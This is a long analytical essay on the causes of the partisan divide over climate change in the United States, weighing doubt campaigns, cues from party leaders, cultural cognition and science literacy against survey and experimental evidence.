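American newspapers also seem to have been unusual in how much uncertainty they conveyed about climate change. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* describes a comparison of climate stories from 2001 and 2007, which found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* used twice as many words suggesting uncertainty as two Spanish papers did. The doubt campaigns could explain the difference, but so could American reporting habits.

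### Did the campaigns move voters?

The evidence that the campaigns shaped what politicians said and did is fairly strong. In the 2009 House debate on the Waxman-Markey bill, Republicans repeatedly cited Heritage Foundation studies of its cost. The Global Climate Coalition worked with Senators Byrd and Hagel to round up votes for their 1997 resolution. Talking points for a June 2001 White House meeting with the coalition credited it with helping persuade President Bush to reject Kyoto. Brulle told Grist that the coalition "achieved enormous success", which seems right on policy, although other lobbies wanted the same outcomes. But the coalition's best-known victory united the parties, since the Senate vote for the Byrd-Hagel resolution was unanimous.

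The timing of the campaigns fits poorly with the divide among voters. The coalition spent its first nine years telling Congress and the press that the science was uncertain, yet in 1998 Democrats and Republicans were still equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of warming had begun. The steepest fall in Republican belief came between 2008 and 2010, after the coalition had disbanded in 2002 and Exxon had stopped funding several think tanks in the mid-2000s. The delay suggests that something else set off the fall, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the campaigns, which could have taken years to work and which the think tanks continued after the coalition closed.

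The $13 million advertising campaign against Kyoto in autumn 1997 is a rough test of paid advertising, because it overlapped with the months between Krosnick and colleagues' two surveys. National opinion barely moved in that time. Strong Republicans became less likely to expect future warming, but they were also hearing Republican politicians attack Clinton's treaty, and the surveys can't separate the effect of the advertisements from that of the politicians. The advertisements were also mainly about gasoline prices, so they are a poor test of whether advertising can spread doubt about the science.

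The campaigners' own research also does little to show whether they created the divide. The 1998 plan cites a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" in which 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of a long-term human effect. The pollsters presented one side of the argument and asked for an immediate reaction. The plan doesn't report whether the effect lasted a week or differed by party. The utilities' 1991 survey was even less encouraging for its sponsors, because some people became more worried about climate change simply from taking part.

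An experiment published in 2004 varied how news stories treated global warming. Readers of the version that emphasized controversy were among the least certain about global warming, but so were readers in the control group. Readers with strong environmental values were less swayed by the stories. Stories about a scientific dispute may therefore matter more to people without firm views, so they may have had more influence in the early 1990s than in 2009.

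It is also hard to see why a general campaign of doubt would have worked on only one party. The utilities chose their audiences by age, income and education, the petroleum institute's team wanted to reach "average citizens", and Luntz targeted swing voters. Until 2008, most of the widening of the party gap in Gallup's data came from Democrats becoming more convinced, the opposite of what the campaigns sought.

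Defenders of the campaign explanation can reply to this last point that the evidence for human-caused warming grew much stronger between 1990 and 2008, and Republicans might have moved along with Democrats if nobody had given them reasons not to. On this view, the campaigns' main effect was to prevent a rise in Republican belief, which a poll can't show. *Foundations of climate change denial*, from November 2025, makes a broad version of the claim. It cites a poll in which only 53 percent of Americans said that most scientists think global warming is happening, and attributes the misunderstanding largely to the organized countermovement. The reply is plausible, but the poll doesn't show what caused the misunderstanding, and no study of the campaigns measures which voters heard their messages and then follows what those voters came to believe.

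People close to the think tanks disagree about how much influence these groups had. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist and Cato Institute fellow who doubts the consensus, said they had "relatively little" influence on the debate. Nicolas Loris of the Heritage Foundation thought it "partly true" that think tanks had prolonged the debate, mainly through their work on the cost of climate policy.

Most likely, the campaigns supplied arguments, experts and cost estimates that Republican politicians and conservative commentators later used when climate became a fight with a Democratic president. The campaigns would then be important to the divide but not its direct cause among voters, and the politicians would have had more influence on when it opened and whom it affected. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have tested this possibility by comparing doubt campaigns with party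 leaders.

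## Did voters follow their party's leaders?

According to the elite-cue theory, most voters know little about most issues, so they adopt the positions of leaders they trust and reject those of leaders they distrust. Few people can judge a climate model, but almost anyone can find out which politicians believe its results. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes such cues as an often unreliable shortcut that people use instinctively to save effort. If the theory is right, Americans split over climate mainly because their leaders did, and might not have split if their leaders had agreed.

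### From cue to opinion

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of the theory in 1992. Kousser and Tranter (2018) explain it in three steps in *The influence of political leaders on climate change attitudes*. People first receive a message from a politician, perhaps through the news. They then accept or resist it, roughly according to how well it fits their party and values. The messages they accept stay with them as "considerations", and they answer a pollster from whichever ones come to mind rather than from a single true opinion.

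Suppose a Republican remembers ten things she has heard about global warming, four worrying and six dismissive, and answers questions about it based on whichever comes to mind first. She will express doubt 60 percent of the time. If she then hears and accepts five more dismissive remarks from Republican senators, she will express doubt 11 times in 15, or 73 percent of the time, without having learned anything about the climate.

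The model implies that people who ignore politics should barely change their views when leaders disagree, because they receive few cues, while people who follow the news closely should end up furthest apart. *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, presents graphs by Michael Tesler in which better-educated liberals and conservatives differ more over global warming than less-educated ones do. But education is only a rough measure of attention to politics, and the pattern has other possible explanations.

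People can also reject a position because the other party's leaders support it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, quote Bob Inglis, the South Carolina congressman who later lost his seat after proposing a carbon tax. In his first six years in the House, he dismissed climate change without looking into the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it," he said, and so he was against it. Researchers call this backlash, or out-group cue-taking. Kousser and Tranter work out how the predictions of backlash differ from those of simply following one's own side, and the table extends their reasoning to cases where only one leader speaks.

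| What voters hear | If they only follow their own leaders | If they only recoil from the other side's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own leader takes a position | They move toward it | They don't move |
| Only the other side's leader takes a position | They don't move | They move away from it |
| The two leaders disagree | The parties move apart | The parties move apart |
| The two leaders agree | Both parties move toward the shared position | Both parties move away from it |

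Republican and Democratic leaders disagreed about climate for most of the years in which the public divided, so polls would look the same whether voters were following their own party's leaders or reacting against the other party's. The difference matters to anyone who issues warnings. If Republicans were mostly following their own leaders, Democrats did little harm by talking about climate, but if Republicans were mostly reacting against Democrats, prominent Democratic warnings may have reduced support for the cause.

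### Opinion and the news over time

Public worry about climate change swung widely in the 2000s while the scientific consensus held steady. In Gallup polls cited by Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*, the share of Americans who worried about climate change "a great deal" rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, then fell to 28 percent in 2010.

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain such swings. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. To combine polls with different wording, they used a technique by the political scientist James Stimson that tracks how answers to each question change. They then tested five possible influences on the index: extreme weather, public access to accurate scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and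 campaigning by advocacy groups on either side.

Cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Media coverage also mattered, but it mostly reflected those two factors. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little. Brulle and colleagues concluded that political mobilization affects concern far more than efforts to inform people do.

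The study's nine years of data cover only 36 quarters, a small number for separating the effects of five influences and the economy, especially when a recession, a new president and a climate bill arrived within months of each other. The index also covers the whole country, so it would hardly change if Democrats became more worried and Republicans less worried by the same amount. The study is therefore decent evidence that politicians affect how much Americans worry, but it can't show that they widened the gap between the parties.

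In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*, Merkley and Stecula (2018) found that Democratic politicians' messages on climate were more prominent in American news coverage than sceptical messages. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) built an index of climate scepticism from nearly 200 polls, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986 to 2014, and used software to measure news coverage over the same periods. Scepticism moved with the cues from party leaders in the news, especially those from Democrats, among Republican voters as well as the public overall.

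In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank often critical of mainstream environmentalism, they argued that Republicans had overwhelmingly heard about the danger of climate change from politicians they already opposed. They also argued that even mainstream conservative outlets had a more mixed record than is usually claimed. Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* quotes their view that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. The campaign could still have influenced the public indirectly, through politicians.

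Counting messages doesn't show how much each one affected people. One remark from a trusted talk-radio host could affect a conservative listener more than a month of Democratic speeches on the evening news. Democratic politicians also appear in climate news most often when they are trying to pass legislation, so a Republican who grew more doubtful in 2009 may have been reacting to the Waxman-Markey bill's likely effect on energy prices rather than to the people promoting it.

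Gallup's figures also only partly fit the backlash account. Republican belief changed little while Gore was most prominent and dropped sharply only after 2008. Perhaps a president repels the other party's voters more than a former vice president does, or perhaps Republican politicians became more united in their opposition after losing the White House. Backlash cannot explain why Democrats became more convinced, which accounted for most of the growth in the partisan gap before 2008. They were more likely following their own leaders, or the science.

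### Climate compared with evolution

Conservatives are also more likely than liberals to doubt evolution, another finding that scientists consider settled. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but had no bearing on whether they doubted evolution. This difference suggests that their doubts about climate change don't come simply from distrust of science.

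That alone would be weak evidence, because people who follow the news differ from people who don't in many other ways. Tesler therefore looked for times and places in which the cues were different. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. The United States was also the only country where political interest predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

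Values alone don't easily explain the parties' early agreement or the finding from the 1990s. It may be that few people at the time had yet connected global warming with higher taxes and new regulation. But people usually learn of such connections from politicians and commentators, so this explanation relies on much of the elite-cue theory.

Tesler also ran a national survey experiment, which suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not change doubts about evolution. Many people learn their views on evolution at church, and a senator's opinion is unlikely to change those views.

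### Changing the name on the same policy

Experiments can separate the effect of a party's endorsement from the effects of other events, because researchers can change who endorses a policy and keep everything else the same. In a well-known experiment described by Van Boven and colleagues, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave liberal and conservative students either a generous or a stringent welfare policy and told them that 95 percent of one party's House members supported it. Liberals favored the policy if they were told Democrats supported it, and conservatives if they were told Republicans did, whether it was generous or stringent.

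Van Boven and colleagues did the same for climate in 2014 with a national panel of 1,056 people. Some respondents read about cap-and-trade, the approach of the Waxman-Markey bill, and others read about a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which offsets the new tax with cuts to other taxes. Half of each group read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse. Respondents rated their support from −3 to +3.

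| Average support | Democrats propose it | Republicans propose it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic respondents | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republican respondents | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Difference between the two | 1.52 | 0.18 |

Democratic and Republican respondents disagreed sharply about a carbon price when Democrats proposed it, but nearly agreed when Republicans did. The type of policy mattered much less. Respondents liked a carbon tax slightly more than cap-and-trade, but this preference was no stronger among Republicans than among Democrats, even though conservative economists had promoted the tax as the conservative option.

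Even so, Democrats on average supported a carbon price backed by Republicans, while Republicans were neutral toward one backed by Democrats. This fits the common view that Democrats care more about the problem, and it means that party labels added to a difference that already existed. In both versions, one party was in favor and the other against, so the results can't show whether voters were following their own party or reacting against the other.

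Van Boven and colleagues think that people partly follow what they expect their fellow partisans to think. Respondents guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic policy at −0.82, but the actual average was close to zero. They guessed that the average Democrat would rate a Republican policy at −0.05, but the actual average was 0.85. Statistically, these guesses accounted for much of the effect of the party labels. But people's own views may have shaped their guesses, rather than the other way around, since people often assume that others in their group agree with them.

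Inglis told the researchers about speaking to Republicans in Salt Lake City, where trapped air often worsens pollution. Nobody asked a question in public, but afterwards people told him privately that something had to be done. He thought they were afraid that one loud person in the crowd would attack anybody who raised a hand.

In Australia, researchers could vary what leaders agreed about without inventing their positions. Malcolm Turnbull and Tony Abbott had both recently led the country's main right-leaning alliance, the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties. Turnbull had supported emissions trading, while Abbott had campaigned against it and repealed the carbon price. Kousser and Tranter put two questions into a national mail survey that 1,211 people returned in 2015 and 2016. A randomly chosen part of the sample received versions that named the leaders and their positions, and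 the rest received the questions alone.

The first question was about an emissions trading scheme, and some respondents were told that both Turnbull and the Labor leader, Bill Shorten, had favored one. With the names, support was 58 percent rather than 49 among Coalition voters, 80 rather than 90 among supporters of Labor, the main center-left party, and 88 rather than 97 among Greens. The gap between Labor and Coalition supporters therefore shrank from 41 points to 22, but slightly more than half of that change came from lower support among Labor supporters. Kousser and Tranter suggest that Turnbull's name made the scheme look less ambitious to the left.

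The second question was about a national target for renewable energy, which Shorten wanted to keep and Abbott's government wanted to lower. Among Coalition supporters, 70 percent wanted to keep the target when the question left out the leaders' names, and 54 percent did when it included them. Including the names raised support by only two points among Labor supporters and four among Greens supporters. People with no party gave nearly the same answers to both versions of both questions, as the theory predicts for voters who have no leader to follow.

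Coalition supporters moved toward climate policy after hearing Turnbull's name and away from it after hearing Abbott's. The shift toward Turnbull's position is good evidence that they were following their leader, because backlash against Shorten would have pushed them the other way. Labor supporters' shift on the trading scheme looks more like backlash. Neither following nor backlash seems confined to one side of politics.

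Merkley and Stecula also ran a cue experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They took the results as further evidence that Republicans react against Democratic cues. Because these workers are not a random sample of Americans, the experiment is better evidence that backlash occurs than of how common it is.

### Donald Trump as a test

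President Trump has called climate change a hoax and withdrawn the United States from international climate agreements. If Republicans follow their leader, his statements should have made them more doubtful about climate change. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* (2019) reports two experiments, one online and one by telephone, that exposed people to Trump's false claims about climate change and then gave some of them a fact-check. The claims alone made people's factual beliefs less accurate. The fact-checks made those beliefs more accurate on average, but they worked less well on Republicans and didn't change views on climate policy.

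Polls during Trump's first term show different trends in Republican opinion. An analysis reprinted in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy journal, found that fewer Republicans accepted human-caused warming in 2017 and suggested that a "Trump Effect" was partly responsible. Those who changed their answers mostly moved to "don't know" rather than denial. Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe in climate* reports a Monmouth University poll of 802 adults in which Republican belief in climate change had risen from 49 percent in 2015 to 64 percent about three years later. Both findings can be true because the Monmouth poll asked whether a changing climate was causing extreme weather and rising seas, which someone can accept without believing that humans caused the change.

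Young Republicans are the more serious problem for the theory that voters followed their party's leaders. In 2017, 26 percent of Republicans under 45 believed in human-driven climate change, the same share as among those over 45, according to EPIC (2025), the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. By 2025, the share had risen to 42 percent among the younger group and 29 percent among the older, even though Donald Trump, the party's most prominent figure, denied human-driven climate change for most of those years.

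An advocate of the elite-cue theory could say that younger people follow politics less and so receive fewer cues, which is consistent with Zaller's model. Or most Republicans who were willing to follow their leaders into doubt may have already done so by 2010, so Trump had few left to move. Either explanation may be right, but both explain only why a very strong cue had a small effect. Some other influence, such as school, friends or experience of the weather, is needed to explain why young Republicans became more convinced.

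### Do leaders follow voters instead?

Politicians want to be re-elected, so they may choose positions their voters already hold. The match between leaders and voters would then be weak evidence of who influenced whom. Timothy Wirth, a former Democratic senator from Colorado who helped arrange Hansen's 1988 testimony, told Van Boven and colleagues that members of Congress don't vote on what they believe: "They cast their votes based on where their constituents are."

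Australia shows how hard it can be to tell whether politicians are leading voters or following them. In 2007 both major parties supported emissions trading in some form. In 2009 Turnbull, then leader of the opposition Liberal Party, negotiated the details with the Labor government, and that December his party replaced him with Abbott by a single vote. Andrew Southcott, a Liberal member of parliament, told Kousser and Tranter that the politicians were reacting to "a groundswell of voters in rural areas" who cared about the economy. Penny Wong, the Labor minister who had negotiated with Turnbull, blamed hard-liners inside the Liberal Party. Each account suits the person giving it, and both could be partly true.

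The strongest reply to the objection is that the experiments used random assignment. Naming a leader changed Coalition supporters' answers about the policy. If voters held firm views and merely rewarded politicians who shared them, it would have changed only their opinion of the leader. Kousser and Tranter also point to a field experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, in which voters adjusted their own positions after learning where politicians stood. In the United States, Congress divided before the public did, which is further evidence that voters followed their leaders.

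The replies show that leaders can move voters, but not how much of the American divide leaders created. A survey experiment measures an answer a few seconds after the cue, usually on a technical policy that few people had thought much about. Being told that Republicans back a carbon tax is also very different from hearing twenty years of contradictory signals from Congress, television and neighbors.

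The experiments also don't explain why leaders took the positions they did. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, described how safe districts favor nominees from a party's edge, who then elect the party's leaders in Congress and influence which bills emerge from committee. Politicians could therefore be following a small group of primary voters and donors while the much larger group of ordinary partisans follows the politicians. Inglis's defeat in 2010 is an example of what the small group can do. Sherman and Van Boven, reviewing research on the public and climate policymakers, describe each as influencing the other.

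Party cues also affect what politicians hear from voters. In the 2014 panel, 43 percent of Democrats agreed to email their representative in support of a policy that Democrats had proposed, compared with 22 percent of Republicans. When Republicans had proposed it, 30 percent of each party agreed. A Republican member of Congress whose party opposes a Democratic bill will receive relatively little mail from Republicans who favor it, and might reasonably conclude that there are none.

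### Is the split among leaders permanent?

If voters take cues from leaders, it matters whether leaders' positions can change. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, and her co-authors tested two views in a 2025 article. On the "intrinsic" view, beliefs about climate have become part of political identity and the two sides grow steadily more extreme. On the "instrumental" view, politicians increase the conflict when events make climate useful to them, so disagreement should rise and fall.

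American University's *Dana Fisher, Up and Down With… Polarisation?* summarizes a study of the climate debate in Congress and in the media of four swing states, Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Ohio, from 2013 to 2017. Polarization went up and down, often as different people entered or left the debate. Domestic political events such as elections and policy battles drove it more than outside events such as natural disasters and global climate talks. The researchers took this as support for the instrumental view.

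Changes in who was speaking could also explain the shifts in polarization. If moderate Republicans stop talking about climate before an election, the debate becomes more polarized even though no politician has changed position. This is still bad for voters who rely on cues, because they hear only the most vocal people on each side. Five years is also too short to rule out a slow drift toward the extremes beneath the fluctuations.

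The gap between the parties in Pew's polls has stayed wide since 2016, even though leaders have argued about climate much more in some years than in others. Voters may have needed cues from their leaders to become divided, but they seem able to stay divided without constant new ones.

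## Do people fit their view of a risk to their worldview?

The divide could outlast the cues that set it off, partly because climate beliefs have become tied to things that change more slowly than the news, such as people's ideas about how society should be run. If people fit their beliefs about risk to their group's values, which is called cultural cognition, then many hear a warning about greenhouse gases partly as a judgment on business, government and those in charge, and they weigh the evidence accordingly.

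### From *Risk and Culture* to Yale

The idea that people fit their view of a risk to their worldview grew out of *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who turned their ideas into a research program, sums up their theory in two claims in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. The first is that a community protects its way of life by treating those who break its rules as a danger to everyone. Douglas's examples included the biblical Israelites, who believed that disobeying God would bring fever and blight. The second is that people tend to adopt beliefs about danger that support the way of life they prefer. On this theory, arguments over pollution or nuclear power are also arguments about the ideal society.

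Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or family background determines what a person may do.

Douglas and Wildavsky thought people held these beliefs because the beliefs sustained their way of life. Many social scientists distrust such explanations because they seem to give a society purposes of its own. Kahan and his collaborators, who included the psychologist Paul Slovic, kept the two dimensions but looked for the cause in individual psychology. The most important mechanism they proposed is identity-protective cognition. People get friendship, status and self-respect from their groups, so they unconsciously bring their beliefs, including factual ones, into line with the group's.

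The theory was hard to test until researchers could measure worldviews. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first attempt around 1990 with surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. He built separate scales for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism. Later researchers often found that answers to questions on the same scale correlated only weakly, and that the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, a combination for which the theory makes no clear prediction. Kahan's group therefore gave each respondent a single position on each of two scales.

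| Scale | Statement that moves a person toward the first end | Statement that moves a person toward the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy to egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualism to communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

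The full version has 13 statements on the first scale and 17 on the second, and respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with each. None of the 30 mentions the environment. Americans answer the statements within each scale consistently enough for researchers to treat each scale as measuring a single attitude.

### Why hierarchical individualists would doubt a warning

Hierarchical individualists, who favor a ranked social order and little collective interference, have two reasons to resist environmental warnings. If factories and cars are dangerous, the government has grounds to restrict commerce and industry, which individualists value. And if the danger has been growing for decades, the people who run companies and public agencies have failed at their jobs, which is an uncomfortable thought for people who respect authority. Egalitarian communitarians, who favor equality and collective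 responsibility, tend to see industry as a source of unfairness and selfishness, so they find it easy to believe that it is also harmful.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. People in the top half of both the hierarchy and individualism scales rated it 3.15 on average, and people in the bottom half of both rated it 7.4.

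The groups also worry about different things, so that gap doesn't just reflect some people worrying more than others about everything. Kahan's example is the rancher in cigarette advertisements, who doesn't worry about the methane from his cows but fears that loosening morals will ruin the country. In Kahan's surveys, worldview also predicted whether people thought that private guns increase violent crime and whether they thought that abortion endangers women's health. Egalitarian communitarians worried more than hierarchical individualists about both climate change and nuclear waste. A general suspicion of big industry explains this combination better than concern for the climate alone, which would be a reason to be lenient toward nuclear plants because they emit very little carbon dioxide.

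Worldview may also explain what researchers call the white male effect, in which white men rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. Kahan's group reasoned that hierarchical white men had the most to lose from environmental warnings, because they owed their status to positions in industry and government, while hierarchical women owed theirs mainly to their roles at home. In a national sample of 1,800 people, the racial difference in views of environmental risk disappeared once the researchers accounted for worldview, and the gender difference disappeared once they accounted for the extreme skepticism of hierarchical white men. The result is impressive because the theory predicted which men would be skeptical. But the survey didn't measure whether those men felt their status was under threat, so the proposed reason remains a guess.

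### Who counts as an expert?

If people judge evidence by whether it suits their group, we would expect them to judge scientists the same way. Kahan, the political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith and the legal scholar Donald Braman tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They asked a large, nationally representative sample of American adults to imagine advising a friend on whether a book's author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author was fictional, with a doctorate and a professorship from elite universities. The researchers varied only what he had written. Some participants read an excerpt in which he called the danger serious and well established, and others read one in which he called it small or unproven.

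Most egalitarian communitarians accepted the climate scientist as an expert when he warned of high risk, while most hierarchical individualists did not. When he played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were much more likely than egalitarian communitarians to trust him. The researchers found similar reversals for authors writing about nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

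The experiment suggests how two people who both respect science can disagree about what scientists think. If each counts only the researchers they agree with as real experts, each will eventually remember a long list of experts on their own side, and telling them to listen to the experts won't settle the argument.

It doesn't prove that anybody was reasoning badly, though. Suppose two readers are both 80 percent sure that a professor is reliable, and both assume that a reliable professor reaches the right conclusion 90 percent of the time and an unreliable one only half the time. The first reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that climate change is a serious danger, and the second thinks there is an 80 percent chance. The professor then says that it is serious. By the ordinary rules of probability, the first reader's confidence that the professor is reliable should fall to about 68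 percent, and the second's should rise to about 86 percent. Both readers have judged the professor partly by how likely the claim seemed to them, and they can do this without protecting an identity. Most people would likewise trust a doctor less if the doctor told them that smoking was harmless.

Davies's *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism* calls this rival account the Different Background Belief Hypothesis. Kahan's best evidence against it is an experiment on nanotechnology. Most participants knew little or nothing about the subject, but they still divided by worldview after reading the same balanced information. Even this result doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because participants presumably already had beliefs about how far to trust industry and new technology in general.

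### Why it can pay to be wrong

Kahan doesn't think people who reason this way are being foolish. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, argues in a post that cultural cognition isn't a bias but "an integral component of human rationality". It supports this by comparing what a person stands to lose from two kinds of mistake.

One person's opinion, vote or shopping makes no noticeable difference to global emissions, so someone who wrongly dismisses climate change faces the same weather as he would if he accepted it. But misjudging where his friends and colleagues stand can harm him. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells her department that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Either might be shunned by people whose company and help they depend on. Each of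 them therefore risks least by believing what their peers believe, whether or not it is true.

Everyone faces the same incentive, though, and if each person sensibly holds the belief that suits their circle, the country may fail to agree on facts it needs to protect itself. Kahan and colleagues call this the "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains from grazing one more animal. If this account is right, better education won't necessarily help, because people who are good with evidence are also good at finding reasons to keep their group's view. The same 2012 survey found the widest divide among the most scientifically literate.

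Kahan and colleagues offered this argument as a provisional interpretation that needed experimental tests. Their survey measured worldviews, knowledge and concern, but not whether people who disagreed with their group lost friends or expected to. If the argument is right, someone whose friends hold mixed opinions should feel much less pressure than the refinery worker, and a survey of people's social circles could check that.

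A person can also keep his friends without changing his beliefs by staying quiet, as Bob Inglis's listeners in Salt Lake City seem to have done. Kahan and colleagues can answer that people conform unconsciously, and that they also want to avoid the discomfort of privately disagreeing with those they admire. That may well be true of committed members of a group. But many other people rarely talk about climate change, so their beliefs about it can't help or hurt them much socially.

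### Is the theory circular?

Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge and the theory's most persistent critic, argues that its logic is circular. The theory's scales count people as individualists if they agree that the government interferes too much, and cutting greenhouse gas emissions would require a good deal of government interference. The finding that individualists are less worried about climate change may therefore show little more than that people who dislike regulation worry less about a problem that calls for it, and calling their attitude a culture doesn't explain where it came from.

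The charge is partly right, because worldview scores are attitudes, and a correlation between two sets of attitudes can't show which produced the other. The expert experiment can't settle this either, because the researchers randomly assigned the scientist's opinion but not the participants' values. But the theory did make predictions that could have failed. You couldn't predict from somebody's dislike of regulation that he would judge a professor's competence by the professor's conclusion, or that the white male effect would come from one kind of white man. A sensible definition of individualism also wouldn't include a view on whether abortion is medically safe.

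Van der Linden and his colleagues have also challenged what the theory implies for communication. If people dismiss experts who threaten their values, then telling them that most climate scientists agree should do little good and might widen the divide. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), a reply to one of Kahan's critiques, reports that this message changed key beliefs about climate change and that a large replication supported the finding. In another exchange, Kahan and Carpenter's *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’* defended laboratory studies, saying they had helped discredit the idea that public ignorance causes political conflict over science. Both sides of that exchange wanted more field studies.

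### Worldview, party or ideology?

The scales seem to measure more than party, even though hierarchical individualists sound a lot like conservative Republicans. Kahan and colleagues found that worldview and party overlap less than one might expect. The average hierarchical individualist in their sample was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet these two groups were further apart on climate change than party and ideology alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

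The researchers were testing their own worldview scales, and the comparison probably favors those scales. A worldview score averages many answers, so one or two careless answers hardly affect it. People usually report their party and ideology with one answer each, so those measures are cruder. Thirty questions about ordinary conservatism might predict climate opinion as well as the worldview scales do.

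The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3* argues that worldview and ideology are both ways to measure a disposition nobody can observe directly, so it makes little sense to ask which one is "really" the cause, and researchers should use whichever helps them explain and predict. That position is sensible, but if worldview scales and party labels measure the same disposition, then evidence for cultural cognition is also evidence for plain partisan reasoning, and the word "cultural" adds less than it seems to.

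### Does it work outside the United States?

Kahan's group developed the scales by interviewing Americans, and Mary Douglas complained that they felt American. Kahan largely concedes this. Dake's older scales failed to predict risk perceptions when researchers merely translated them into languages such as Swedish, and Kahan suspects that his own would do badly too. He doesn't see why a Swede would react as an American does to a statement about criminals and "welfare cheats". He thinks a fair test needs statements that capture hierarchy and individualism as people in each country understand them. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2018), researchers had used Kahan's scales in at least five other countries, including England, Norway and Slovakia.

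*Truth over identity?* (2022), the largest test elsewhere, found only weak effects in survey answers from 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. Egalitarians and communitarians were more concerned about climate change, as the theory predicts, but the correlations were at most 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cultural cognition, broadly defined, accounted for 3.8 percent of the differences between people in climate beliefs, 2.1 percent in policy preferences and 0.6 percent in actions. Better-educated people were somewhat more likely to accept climate change, whatever their politics.

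Europeans were probably less divided over climate along these lines, although crude measures of worldview could also explain the weak result. The data came from a general European survey that didn't include Kahan's scales. But placing oneself on the political left was an equally weak predictor, and Europeans are used to that question.

Kahan claims that people with opposing values will split over a risk once it has come to stand for something they disagree about, not that the same risks will divide every society. He points out that people with hierarchical values needn't have the same attitude to guns in England as in the United States. His theory is therefore compatible with the European results and with the American parties' near-agreement in 1990. But worldviews alone can't predict when a divide will open or over which risk, so the theory needs something like elite cues to explain how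 a risk gets its meaning.

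## Does scientific knowledge widen the divide?

In a survey that Dan Kahan and his co-authors published in 2012, people who knew more science did not worry more about climate change, and worldview mattered no less among them. These results contradict what researchers call the deficit model of science communication. Many people assume, in line with this model, that climate doubters don't understand the science. Climate models are hard to follow and few people ever learn how they work, so someone who can't judge the evidence may dismiss a slow, distant danger or believe a misleading advertisement.

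### What the 2012 survey measured

In January 2010, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 adults and gave them two tests. One had eight basic science questions from the National Science Foundation, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms (62 percent answered correctly) and whether the Earth goes around the Sun (72 percent). The other had 14 problems that tested numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the respondent has to find the price of the ball. Twelve percent gave the right answer, which is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting.

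The researchers combined the two tests into one score. None of the questions was about the climate, so a high score shows general knowledge of physics and biology as well as skill with numbers, not an understanding of why the planet is warming.

Across the whole sample, people with higher scores were slightly less worried about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for the science questions and −0.09 for numeracy. These small correlations matter mainly because the deficit model predicts positive ones. Hierarchical individualists, who were more doubtful about climate change, also answered slightly more questions correctly on both tests than egalitarian communitarians.

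Among egalitarian communitarians, people with higher scores worried a little more (a correlation of 0.08), while among hierarchical individualists they worried a little less (−0.12). Knowledge seemed to move people further toward the view already common in their group.

These correlations are tiny. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in concern that test scores account for, which is about 0.6 percent among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4 percent among hierarchical individualists. The two groups' average ratings, by comparison, were more than four points apart on the survey's 0-to-10 scale.

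The table uses the study's regression coefficients to estimate roughly how ratings on that scale vary with knowledge. The estimates are for people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. A low test score is one standard deviation below average (roughly the 16th percentile), and a high score is one above (roughly the 84th).

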